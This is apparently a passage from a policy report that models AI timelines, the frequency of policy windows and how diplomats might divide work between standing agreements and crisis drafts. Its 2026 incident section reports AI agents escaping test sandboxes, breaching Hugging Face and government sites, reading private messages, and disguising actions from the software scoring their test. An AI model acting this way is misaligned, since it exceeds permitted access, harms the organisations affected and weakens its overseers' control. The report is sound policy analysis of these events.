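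The dates of the forecasts also matter, because all those in the table except the AI Futures Project's came before a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The project's new dates rest more on that report than on any other single source. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the project now infers below 4%.

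Outsiders cannot fully check that report because, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers. In OpenAI's records of its own work, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

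Past forecasts, however, give little reason to trust the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These underestimates make it risky for a ministry to plan around 2050 alone, though 18 months of them cannot show that a 2050 forecast is wrong.

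The short forecasts are not stable either. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Because forecasts can change this quickly, a planner should test the budget against at least one short and one long deadline.

### The chance of being ready in time

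A simple model shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose there is a constant risk that the deadline arrives in any given month, provided it has not arrived already. The time left then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is *m* years and a measure has a lead time of *L* years, the chance that the measure matures before the deadline is

**P(ready in time) = e^(−L/m)**

The median time left is about 0.69 × *m*, so a mean of 3 years gives a median of about 2, and a mean of 15 gives a median of about 10.

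| Mean time left | Median time left | Ready in time, *L* = 6 years | Ready in time, *L* = 0.5 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 2 years | e^(−2) = 14% | e^(−0.167) = 85% |
| 15 years | about 10 years | e^(−0.4) = 67% | e^(−0.033) = 97% |

With the short deadline, the quick measure is about six times as likely to be ready, so the slow one has to be worth about six times as much to be an equally good choice. With the long deadline, the slow measure needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much. A six-year project is therefore a poor choice if the forecast deadline is short, but an ordinary one if it is long.

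A planner who gives both deadlines equal weight should average the probabilities, which gives the slow measure a 40% chance and the quick one 91%. Averaging the two means first, to get 9 years, would give the slow measure a 51% chance, which is too high because it ignores how badly slow work does when the deadline is short.

If governments could use a pause to push the short deadline back by exactly two years, the six-year measure would face only four years of risk. By the same formula, its chance of being ready in time would rise from 14% to 26%.

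Real forecasts don't exactly follow an exponential curve. A curve with Ord's median of 12 years gives a 25% chance that the deadline comes within five years, close to his own estimate of about one in five. But it puts the 90th percentile at 40 years, far short of his 100. It also keeps the risk constant from the first month, while forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect the risk to build to a peak. The model is good enough for comparing lead times of a few years, but not for predictions about the distant future.

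### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on when to work

The formula shows whether work would be ready in time, but not whether people would do it better later. Ord addresses that question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argues that people are "nearsighted" about time, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. All else equal, this favours waiting, since someone who spends a decade on a detailed solution may find that the problem has changed or that others would have solved it anyway.

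But Ord also described several kinds of work that are better done early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits in all the years that follow, and recruiting people or raising money can produce much more labour later. Some projects also have stages that must be completed in order, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure about this. He thought it plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later, while early work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable.

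For AI diplomacy, this means training officials and building expert networks should come early, while detailed treaty clauses can often wait until the technology is clearer. This division between early and later work differs from the one between standing work and crisis preparation, because training a crisis team is also a lasting improvement. Ord was writing when surveyed experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. If only two years remain, there is much less future labour to recruit and much less uncertainty about what the AI will look like, which weakens the case for waiting to draft.

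Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that an extra unit of work is likely to matter more if AI comes soon, because it adds to a smaller total. Only people already working on the problem can help in that case, whereas many people will have years to work on it if AI comes late.

His first model makes this precise. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the total work done. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total the problem will eventually receive. For an early problem S and a late problem L, the ratio of values is

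**v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]**

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, and *n* measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt counted the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

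He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work in future. If attention to both problems keeps growing exponentially, the value of further work depends on how much each has received so far. This reversed the result, making work on the late problem worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the early scenario. The individual estimates varied widely, with those for *r*(L)/*r*(S) ranging from 1.4 to 30, and he noted that using a different person's figures might reverse the answer.

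The argument carries over to AI agreements with some changes. Suppose a late deadline is twice as likely as an early one, but diplomats will put five times as much work into preparing for it. The next unit of effort then does more good on the early case, provided that effort is equally relevant to both. But agreements may not follow the logarithmic rule. Half of an inspection system may be worth very little, in which case a small effort on the early scenario could achieve nothing. Later diplomats also inherit treaties, habits and grudges from earlier ones, so they cannot handle the late scenarios entirely on their own.

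*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* offers another argument against giving early scenarios extra weight. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is likely to go well, and the note estimates that prevention is worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Work aimed at 2027 must therefore reduce the risk by 30–50% more to be equally valuable. These figures combine guesses by two researchers and deserve little weight. The note is more useful for its practical advice that experienced people who can act immediately should aim at short timelines, while funders, who need time to spend large sums well, should aim nearer to 2035. By the same reasoning, a ministry's existing AI negotiators should work on early deadlines, while a foundation setting up a new programme has more reason to prepare for later ones.

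Ord's recent position is close to this. In *Broad Timelines* he urges governments to do more to prepare for AI that comes early, but suspects specialists in the field may neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and on his forecast it keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. In an August 2026 interview, he told Wiblin that work on short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

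Slow thinking can also produce ideas that nobody would find in a hurry. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear bombers, and that someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. This is only one anecdote, but verifying AI agreements may well require ideas like this.

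### Whether a short deadline favours crisis preparation

A planner who expects little time has a reason to move money from standing work to crisis preparation, since a draft text can be ready in months and standing work has a reputation for being slow. But a draft has to wait for a policy window, and a short deadline leaves less time for one to open.

In the exponential model, the average time left once a measure is ready is again *m*, because the monthly risk never changes. A text that takes half a year to write therefore has an average of 0.85 × 3 = 2.5 years of use before the short deadline, counting cases where it is not ready in time as zero, and about 14.5 years before the long one. If windows open at a steady rate, the short deadline leaves over 80% fewer opportunities to use the text than the long one.

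Shortening the deadline reduces the value of the crisis text far more than that of some standing measures with the same lead time. A measure that delivers most of its benefit on completion, such as agreed definitions for incident reports, loses only about an eighth of its value, because its chance of being ready in time falls from 97% to 85%. Standing work loses more if its benefits build up year by year, as trust between officials does, because a short deadline also cuts those years. However, crises may become more frequent when AI advances quickly, which would restore some of the crisis text's value.

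Crisis preparation can be slow as well. A rough sorting by lead time, based on the examples above and on what each activity requires, looks like this:

| | Probably usable within a year | Probably takes several years |
|---|---|---|
| Standing work | Exchanging test methods; publishing good practice; agreeing definitions | Verified disclosures between rivals; building regulators where none exist |
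| Crisis preparation | Draft clauses; emergency contact lists; a first tabletop exercise | Shutdown powers in national law; trained inspectors and tested verification equipment |

A short deadline favours the projects in the left-hand column, from both rows. How much of the money for those projects should go to crisis preparation depends on how often windows open. The slower projects in the right-hand column justify their cost only if there is a reasonable chance of a late deadline, or if they can produce something useful early, as the International AI Safety Report did with its interim version. Funders can make early results a condition of the grant. An inspection project, for instance, could train a small team and test its methods at one willing company in the first year, before any rival has agreed to let inspectors in.

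## How often AI crises come and how often they open a window

A draft agreement written for a crisis has no effect until a window opens, so its value depends on how often windows open. Headlines about AI incidents are a poor guide to this. In September, Gibson (2026) wrote in *More rogue AI attacks reported* that hardly a week went by without news of an AI agent hacking someone else's system. Yet states still have no binding agreement that limits the most advanced AI.

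### Incidents, crises, windows and agreements

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, helps someone cause it, or nearly does. A crisis is an incident, or a series of them, so serious that senior officials have to make decisions under time pressure. A crisis may open a policy window, and states may use that window to adopt an agreement. Each of these is rarer than the one before, because engineers deal with most incidents, many crises change only domestic policy, and a window can close before states sign an agreement.

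Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) caused harm their operators did not intend. The ledger lists 59 cases for the 15 months from July 2025 to September 2026, or about 47 a year, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

A policy window can open without an incident. In spring 2026, people were alarmed by what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could do, and alarm like that can prompt politicians to act before anyone is hurt.

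It is harder to distinguish an incident from a crisis. VOA asked specialists which events would be serious enough for the United States and China to notify each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Several events in 2026 meet Triolo's test, but probably no AI accident that year meets Chan's, so a planner should choose a threshold before counting.

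### The record for 2026

The best-known breach came in July, when about 700 agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform used across the AI industry. AND Magazine's *Part 2* describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal software service, used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and collected exposed passwords belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident.

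Other companies' models also escaped from tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists breaches by Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini, each affecting three real organisations after someone misconfigured a test environment. Gemini got in by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. In July an Anthropic model also made up a homicide tip and sent it to the Philadelphia police, an incident that fell far short of a crisis.

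The table lists the year's main incidents and alarms. Its last column gives a date by which governments must have known about each one, usually the date of publication. Some officials may have known earlier.

| When | What happened | Who was affected | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Alarm over the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview | Nobody directly | Spring, as a public alarm |
| April–July | Claude models left a faulty test environment | Three organisations | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
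| May | A Gemini model left a faulty test environment | Three companies | Late 2026, in press lists |
| June | An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | The Australian government | September |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face and some of its users | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Before late September | OpenAI agents got into sites of the US Education and Commerce Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The US government | Late September; OpenAI confirmed it |
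| From August | Criminals and state-linked hackers used the AI attack tool ARTEX | Organisations worldwide, and about 67,000 people in South Korea | October; FBI alert on 13 November |
| September | A company reported a data breach by an AI agent to Spain's regulator | People whose data the agent reached | 16 September |
| 25–30 October | An ARTEX agent escaped a researcher's sandbox and took records from WorkOS, a software company | WorkOS and its customers | 2 November; AI cause given on 6 November |
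| Late 2026 | Meta's Muse agent read private messages on employees' phones | Meta employees | Late 2026, through Reuters |
| Reported 4 December | Suspected China-linked hackers used ARTEX against US agencies | Systems linked to the FBI and the Agriculture Department, among others | 4 December, through the *New York Times* |

The Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) adds that no patient records had been found among the files the agent reached. The Muse case comes from Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, which cites a Reuters review of more than 24 internal Meta posts.

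From August, the most harmful cases were deliberate attacks by people using AI agents. ARTEX is a free program that uses commercial or open AI models to test a network's defences by attacking it. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, but by August hackers were using it on real targets. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that people with little technical skill can use it against many targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access within three hours. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet.

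The reported size of an incident can change after officials announce it. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise, an IT software supplier, and said the compromise had enabled access to more than 2,250 client accounts. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reports that four days later the bureau described the same accounts as targets of attempted sign-ins. Many of those attempts may have failed, in which case the harm was much smaller.

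It can even be unclear whether AI caused a crisis. Also on 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA had recently introduced an AI system called SMART, but Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that evening that officials blamed ageing equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the failure (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The stoppage therefore doesn't belong in a count of AI incidents. It might still have opened a window for AI rules if the public had kept believing that SMART was responsible, because politicians respond to what people think happened.

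### Estimating a rate from very few events

The obvious way to estimate how often windows open is to divide the number of windows by the number of years. If there have been none, this gives a rate of zero, which would make crisis preparation worthless. Four years without a window are too few to justify that conclusion. A common correction adds half an event:

**estimated rate = (k + ½) / n**

Here *k* is the number of windows and *n* the number of years. The ½ comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a vague belief about the rate and updates it on the evidence. If windows open independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing *k* of them in *n* years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). The usual vague starting belief, the Jeffreys prior, weights each possible rate in proportion to λ^(−½). Multiplying the two gives a gamma distribution with mean (k + ½)/n.

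No binding international agreement on advanced AI came through a policy window in the four years from 2023 to 2026, so *k* is 0. A planner who would accept something weaker might count the US–China incident channel of September 2026 as one, but would also have to judge that the summer's incidents helped bring it about. The leaders' summit may explain it just as well.

| Windows counted | Estimated rate | Equivalent to one every | 90% range for the rate | Chance of at least one in the next three years |
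|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 a year | 8 years | 0.0005 to 0.48 | 24% |
| 1 | 1.5/4 = 0.375 a year | 2.7 years | 0.04 to 0.98 | 57% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − (n/(n + 3))^(k + ½), which accounts for uncertainty in the rate. Treating the rate of 0.125 as exact would give 31% instead of 24%.

One judgement about what to count triples the estimate, and the uncertainty ranges are wider than that. If no windows are counted, the data are consistent with anything from about one window every two years to practically none. The estimate is still useful for judging plans. For example, a ministry that expects a chance of a binding treaty every year would need a good reason to think that the future will differ from the past four years. At 47 incidents and 0.125 windows a year, there would be about one window for every 380 incidents.

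### Why the rate is probably not constant

The formula assumes that windows open independently, but AI incidents often share a cause. ARTEX accounts for the thefts in South Korea, the ConnectWise compromise, the WorkOS breach and, if the December reports are right, some of the intrusions into US agencies. Four incidents with one cause may open only one window. Windows may therefore come in clusters separated by long gaps, in which case four quiet years would be weaker evidence of a low rate than the formula implies.

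The rate may also be rising as AI becomes more capable. Suppose it has doubled every year since 2023. The four years from 2023 to 2026 would count as ⅛ + ¼ + ½ + 1 = 1.875 years of observation at the 2026 rate. With no windows counted, the estimate for 2026 becomes 0.5/1.875 = 0.27 windows a year, and the estimate for 2027 is 0.53. If the rate has halved every year, because politicians have become used to AI scares, the same four years count as 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 years at the 2026 rate. The estimate falls to 0.033 for 2026 and 0.017 for 2027. The two estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of about 32, although both assumptions fit the same record of no windows. For the next few years, a planner's assumption about the trend will affect the estimate more than the count of windows will.

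Changes in reporting make the trend hard to see. In Manifold's ledger, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident after it began, so the most recent months will always look quieter than they were. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% named the exact model and version, so outsiders often can't tell whether two incidents are related.

Other changes push the count up. In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. It was the first such report the Spanish regulator had received, but similar breaches may have gone unreported or unrecognised before then. Journalists also began looking harder for incidents after July. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (Slashdot, 2026)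 summarises a *New York Times* report that used accounts from researchers and government officials to identify at least four more OpenAI incidents that year. At least one happened before the Hugging Face breach.

The WorkOS case shows how easily an AI incident can be mistaken for an ordinary breach. The company disclosed the breach on 2 November and attributed it to an escaped AI agent four days later. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that WorkOS had learned this from the researcher running the agent. If the researcher had kept quiet, WorkOS might have kept blaming a human hacker.

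### What earlier shocks led to

A longer history would help. Wilkinson and colleagues draw on Birkland's research on focusing events, but they do not quantify how often such events change policy or how long attention lasts.

By a rough count, three of the paper's six example crises led to major changes in governance. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The attacks of September 2001 brought wide changes in financial monitoring and security cooperation. The financial crisis led to durable international rules, but WannaCry and COVID-19 did not. Climate change, a slower crisis, has led only to commitments that fall short of the problem. The true share is almost certainly lower than half, because policy papers rarely use shocks that changed nothing as examples.

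The dates of past reforms give a similarly rough idea of how long a window lasts. States adopted the first Chernobyl conventions five months after the accident, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The main US banking reform became law in July 2010, nearly two years after the worst of the financial crisis. So a window may stay open for a few months to about two years. But these are all successes, and people may have lost interest sooner in the cases that failed. A planner should probably assume a few months, which is too short for negotiators to start from nothing.

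### Which crises are productive

Wilkinson and colleagues identify four characteristics of the shocks most likely to lead to lasting rules. The problem is clear and undeniable, as when infrastructure fails or people die. The harm falls on all the major powers about equally, so that none can blame the others or gain an advantage. The affected sector already respects technical experts, as finance and cybersecurity do. And the field already has institutions or procedures for coordination. They say the response to the financial crisis succeeded because the crisis had all four characteristics.

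The scores below show how clearly each condition was present in the July breach of Hugging Face and the December reports about US agencies, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The scale and scores are judgements and do not come from the Chatham House paper.

| Condition | Hugging Face, July | US agencies, December |
|---|---|---|
| Clear framing | 1: OpenAI accepted responsibility, but nobody died and no essential service failed | 0: the extent of the damage is unclear |
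| Harm shared by the major powers | 0: one American company's agents attacked another American company | 0: the reported victim is one power and the suspect is the other |
| Respected expertise | 2: independent investigators examined the agents' records | 1: specialists investigated, but politicians sent mixed messages |
| Existing mechanisms | 1: states have forums on cyberattacks, but these deal mainly with the conduct of states | 1: the same forums, and a new US–China channel that no one has tested in a crisis |
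| Total out of 8 | 4 | 2 |

OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot". The investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked out in detail what had happened, and some of their findings made the breach less frightening. The agents had tried to disguise some of their actions, but mainly from the software that scored the test, and the investigators found no sign of a plan against people.

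The facts in December were much less certain. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that investigators did not yet know whether the hackers had obtained particularly sensitive information, and that the breached CIA system was unclassified. The FBI's November alert had not linked ARTEX to the government breaches or attributed them to China. The main US cyber agency, which might have settled such questions, had lost staff to job cuts and gone nearly two years without a confirmed head.

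Adding up the scores may overrate both incidents. If a crisis must meet all four conditions to produce a broad agreement, a zero on shared harm rules out such an agreement, whatever the other scores. Neither incident spread its harm as widely as the financial crisis did. The two cases are therefore consistent with a low rate of binding agreements, even in a year with so many incidents.

### Habituation, blame and growing harm

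Leicht predicted in March 2025 that a "wake-up call" would become less likely as the policy world grew used to AI progress. Some events in 2026 fit that prediction. After the December reports of breaches, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us", and added that he thought the United States did it better. But people were used to espionage long before AI, so his reaction is only weak evidence that they have grown used to AI in particular. The leading Democrat on the House homeland security committee, by contrast, called the breaches "a call to action".

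Repetition can also increase concern. When agents from several companies break into government sites, the problem looks like a fault in the technology rather than a mistake, as it might with one agent in one Australian portal. People probably get used only to harmless breaches, in which the agent takes little and the company apologises. A breach that stopped a hospital from treating patients would still be new. If so, habituation raises the level of harm needed to open a window but does not make windows impossible.

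Blame may be the bigger obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises are least productive when people dispute the origin, treat expertise as partisan or can blame particular actors. In the December breaches, at least the origin was disputed and there were particular actors to blame. China's embassy denied involvement and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear the country. But its statement, as carried in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, also called for new international rules. Blame had not ended diplomatic interest altogether, although a call for rules is easy to make and may have been partly for show.

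When a company causes a crisis, the pressure for action tends to go to the courts. A dozen US states are suing OpenAI, and California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face breach. The security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the company behind a harmful agent to the owner of a dog that bites. His comparison is a sensible way to assign liability, but it can let other governments treat the problem as one company's negligence and see no need for an international agreement.

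The harm is growing, however. The early test breaches mostly exposed files and passwords, but by November criminals had used ARTEX to take the personal data of tens of thousands of people. In early December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it was seeing such tools increasingly often, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. The National Security Agency also warned on 2 December that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though it and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. Weaker encryption would hurt banks and governments everywhere, so it comes closer to the shared harm that Wilkinson and colleagues look for than anything in the 2026 table.

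More harm does not necessarily open more windows, because much of the recent growth has been in crime and spying, where governments can easily blame each other. Governments could respond to ARTEX with either blame or cooperation. A Chinese engineer wrote it and attackers mostly run it on Chinese models, so Washington can easily present it as a Chinese threat. But it also works with American models, and its victims and attackers come from many countries, so governments could reasonably treat it as a shared criminal problem. A narrow agreement against such tools would be easier to reach if they took the second view.

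For a binding agreement on the most advanced AI, 0.125 windows a year is a reasonable starting estimate and 0.375 is an optimistic one. Growing harm is a reason to test higher rates, but events in 2026 give little support for assuming that the number of windows doubles each year as AI capabilities do. Windows for smaller agreements, such as those on incident notices or criminal attack tools, need a separate count. These agreements require less of each government, so smaller shocks may be enough to make them possible. A planner who prepares only a comprehensive treaty could miss all of these windows.

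## Calculating a split: a worked example

After funding the shared groundwork, a planner can use the lead times, the deadline and how often windows open to calculate how to divide the remaining effort. The small model below illustrates the calculation and does not come from a published source. Several of its inputs are guesses, so its percentages are not recommendations. It is useful mainly for showing which guesses change the answer.

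*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the closest published model. It covers how quickly a philanthropist should spend money on making AGI safe, through research or influence over AI developers, while unspent money earns interest. With the paper's inputs, the best plan usually spent between 5% and 35% of the capital each year. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs and deals with when to spend, whereas a diplomat choosing between two kinds of work can manage with six inputs and a calculator.

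### What each kind of work is worth

Suppose first that the planner puts all the effort into standing work. It has to mature before the deadline, and then it has some chance, *a*, of producing an agreement. With a lead time of *L* years and a mean time left of *m* years, its value is

**A = a × e^(−L/m)**

Crisis preparation needs more luck. The text must be ready before the deadline, a window must open before the deadline, and negotiators must then succeed in using the text. If *l* is the lead time, *w* the number of windows a year and *b* the chance of success once a window opens, the value of putting all the effort into crisis preparation is

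**B = b × e^(−l/m) × w/(w + 1/m)**

The last factor is the chance that a window comes before the deadline. Once the text is ready, windows open at a rate of *w* a year and the deadline arrives at a rate of 1/*m*. The chance that a window comes first is therefore *w*/(*w* + 1/*m*). In this formula, the text gets one try, at the first window after it is ready.

The example uses *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3, *L* = 6 and *l* = 0.5. *b* is lower than *a* because crisis negotiations are hasty, and many participants will not have seen the text before. Neither value is based on data. The example reuses the earlier deadlines, with means of 3 and 15 years, and the earlier rate estimates of 0.125 and 0.375 windows a year.

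### Dividing the effort

Most work has diminishing returns, since the best contacts and the most urgent clauses come first. The model assumes that results grow with the square root of effort, so a quarter of the effort achieves half the result. If *x* is the share of effort that goes to standing work, the total value is

**V = A√x + B√(1 − x)**

At the best split, a little more effort must add the same amount to either kind of work. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving some effort across. The gain from a little more standing work is A/(2√x), and the gain from a little more crisis preparation is B/(2√(1 − x)). Setting them equal and squaring both sides gives A²/x = B²/(1 − x), and therefore

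**x = A²/(A² + B²)**

Because of the squares, work that is twice as valuable gets four times the effort, or 80% of the total.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a square root in a similar problem, where an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's main scenario, halving the computing power for capability research slows it to about 71% of its original pace. Cook and Corlouer expected returns to diminish faster, guessing that doubling spending on influence would make influence grow only 15% faster. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the square root. Their 90% range for the exponent was 0.1 to 0.5, so the square root is at the optimistic end.

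### The four cases

For the short deadline with frequent windows (*m* = 3, *w* = 0.375), the steps are:

1. Standing work: A = 0.5 × e^(−6/3) = 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.068.
2. Chance that the crisis text is ready in time: e^(−0.5/3) = 0.846.
3. Chance that a window then opens before the deadline: 0.375/(0.375 + 0.333) = 0.529.
4. Crisis preparation: B = 0.3 × 0.846 × 0.529 = 0.134.
5. Best standing share: 0.068²/(0.068² + 0.134²) = 20%.

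The same steps give the other three cases.

| Mean time left | Windows a year | A | B | Best share for standing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 49% |
| 3 years | 0.375 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 20% |
| 15 years | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.189 | 76% |
| 15 years | 0.375 | 0.335 | 0.246 | 65% |

With a short deadline and rare windows, the best split is almost even, although the standing work has only a 14% chance of maturing in time. Crisis preparation does no better because there is only a 27% chance that a window opens after the text is ready and before the deadline. A planner who expects a short deadline should therefore move most of the effort to crisis preparation only if they also expect fairly frequent windows.

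The rate at which windows open matters more when time is short. Tripling it lowers the standing share by 29 percentage points with the short deadline but by only 11 with the long one, because a window will probably open within 15 years at either rate.

A planner who gives the four cases equal weight still has to choose one budget. The right method is to average the four values of A (0.201) and the four values of B (0.160) and then apply the formula, which gives 61%. Averaging the four percentages gives only 52%, because it doesn't account for how much more either kind of work can achieve when there is plenty of time.

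The exact share matters less than these differences suggest. An even split achieves at least 95% of the best possible value in all four cases. Larger errors reduce the value more. If a planner chose 20% expecting a short deadline and frequent windows, but the deadline turned out to be long and windows rare, the work would achieve about 17% less than it could have.

### When standing work also helps in a crisis

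So far the two kinds of work have been separate. In practice, negotiators who have spent years agreeing definitions with their counterparts will probably make better use of a draft when a window opens. One way to include this is to multiply B by 1 + 0.5√x, so that crisis preparation becomes up to 50% more effective as the standing share grows. The total value becomes

**V = A√x + B√(1 − x) + 0.5B√(x(1 − x))**

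The best share no longer has a simple formula, but a computer or a few trials with a calculator can find it. For the short deadline with frequent windows, it rises from 20% to 33%, because standing work now helps in a crisis as well as having its own chance of producing an agreement.

The new term is largest when the split is even, because it requires both kinds of work, so it moves the best standing share towards one half. With the long deadline, that share falls from 76% to 68% if windows are rare and from 65% to 59% if they are frequent. With the short deadline and rare windows, it stays at 49%. Standing work's usefulness in a crisis is therefore a reason to do more of it only if it has less than half of the effort. If it already has more than half, there is too little crisis preparation for it to help.

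The 0.5 is another guess. The bonus should cover only the extra help from the remaining standing work, so that the same benefit isn't counted twice. The shared groundwork budget already funds contacts and reporting forms that serve both purposes.

### Which guesses matter most

The table shows how the best standing share changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same. It leaves out the crisis bonus.

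| Change | *m* = 3, *w* = 0.125 | *m* = 3, *w* = 0.375 | *m* = 15, *w* = 0.125 | *m* = 15, *w* = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 20% | 76% | 65% |
| *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 19% | 6% | 44% | 32% |
| *b* falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | 79% | 50% | 93% | 88% |
| *L* falls from 6 to 3 years | 88% | 65% | 82% | 73% |
| *L* rises from 6 to 9 years | 11% | 3% | 68% | 55% |
| *l* rises from 6 months to 1 year | 57% | 26% | 77% | 66% |
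| Returns follow an exponent of 0.2 | 49% | 30% | 67% | 60% |

The chances of success have a large effect on the split everywhere, but only their ratio matters, so doubling *b* gives the same split as halving *a*. Planners therefore only have to judge how many times more likely one route is to succeed than the other, which experienced negotiators may find easier than estimating each chance separately.

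The lead time of standing work is about as important when the deadline is short. Each additional year of lead time then roughly halves the ratio of standing work to crisis preparation, compared with a reduction of only about 12% under the long deadline. A planner with little time should therefore check carefully whether a six-year project could produce something usable in three. If it could, the best standing share would rise from 20% to 65% in the case with frequent windows. The lead time of the draft text matters much less because it is already short.

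The rate of windows could matter most, since the record is so thin. The earlier estimates for 2027 ran from 0.017 to 0.53 windows a year, depending on the trend. At a constant rate of 0.017, the best standing share is 97% with either deadline, so hardly any preparation for a binding treaty is worthwhile. At a constant rate of 0.53, the best share is 16% with the short deadline and 63% with the long one. Narrower agreements need a separate calculation with their own rate.

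This kind of guesswork is normal in the field. Cook, who supplied the inputs for the philanthropic model, reported thinking about each one for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer also ran their model with many random combinations of inputs and looked for spending plans that did well across them. A ministry could do the same with the six inputs here in a spreadsheet.

### What the model leaves out

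Some crises, such as an AI system escaping control, would open a window too late for an agreement to help. Suppose half of the expected windows are of this kind. With a short deadline and frequent windows, the rate of useful windows then falls from 0.375 to 0.1875, and the best standing share rises from 20% to 35%.

Preparations also go out of date. Officials who took part in an exercise change jobs, and draft clauses refer to models that nobody uses any more. Cook and Corlouer assumed that influence over AI developers fades by 25% a year, a half-life of about 2.8 years. If crisis preparations fade at the same rate, the last factor in B becomes *w*/(*w* + 1/*m* + 0.25). The standing share rises to 70% and 32% with the short deadline, and to 94% and 82% with the long one. These increases are too large, because trust between officials also fades, but they show that a draft which may wait eight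 years for a window needs a budget for updates.

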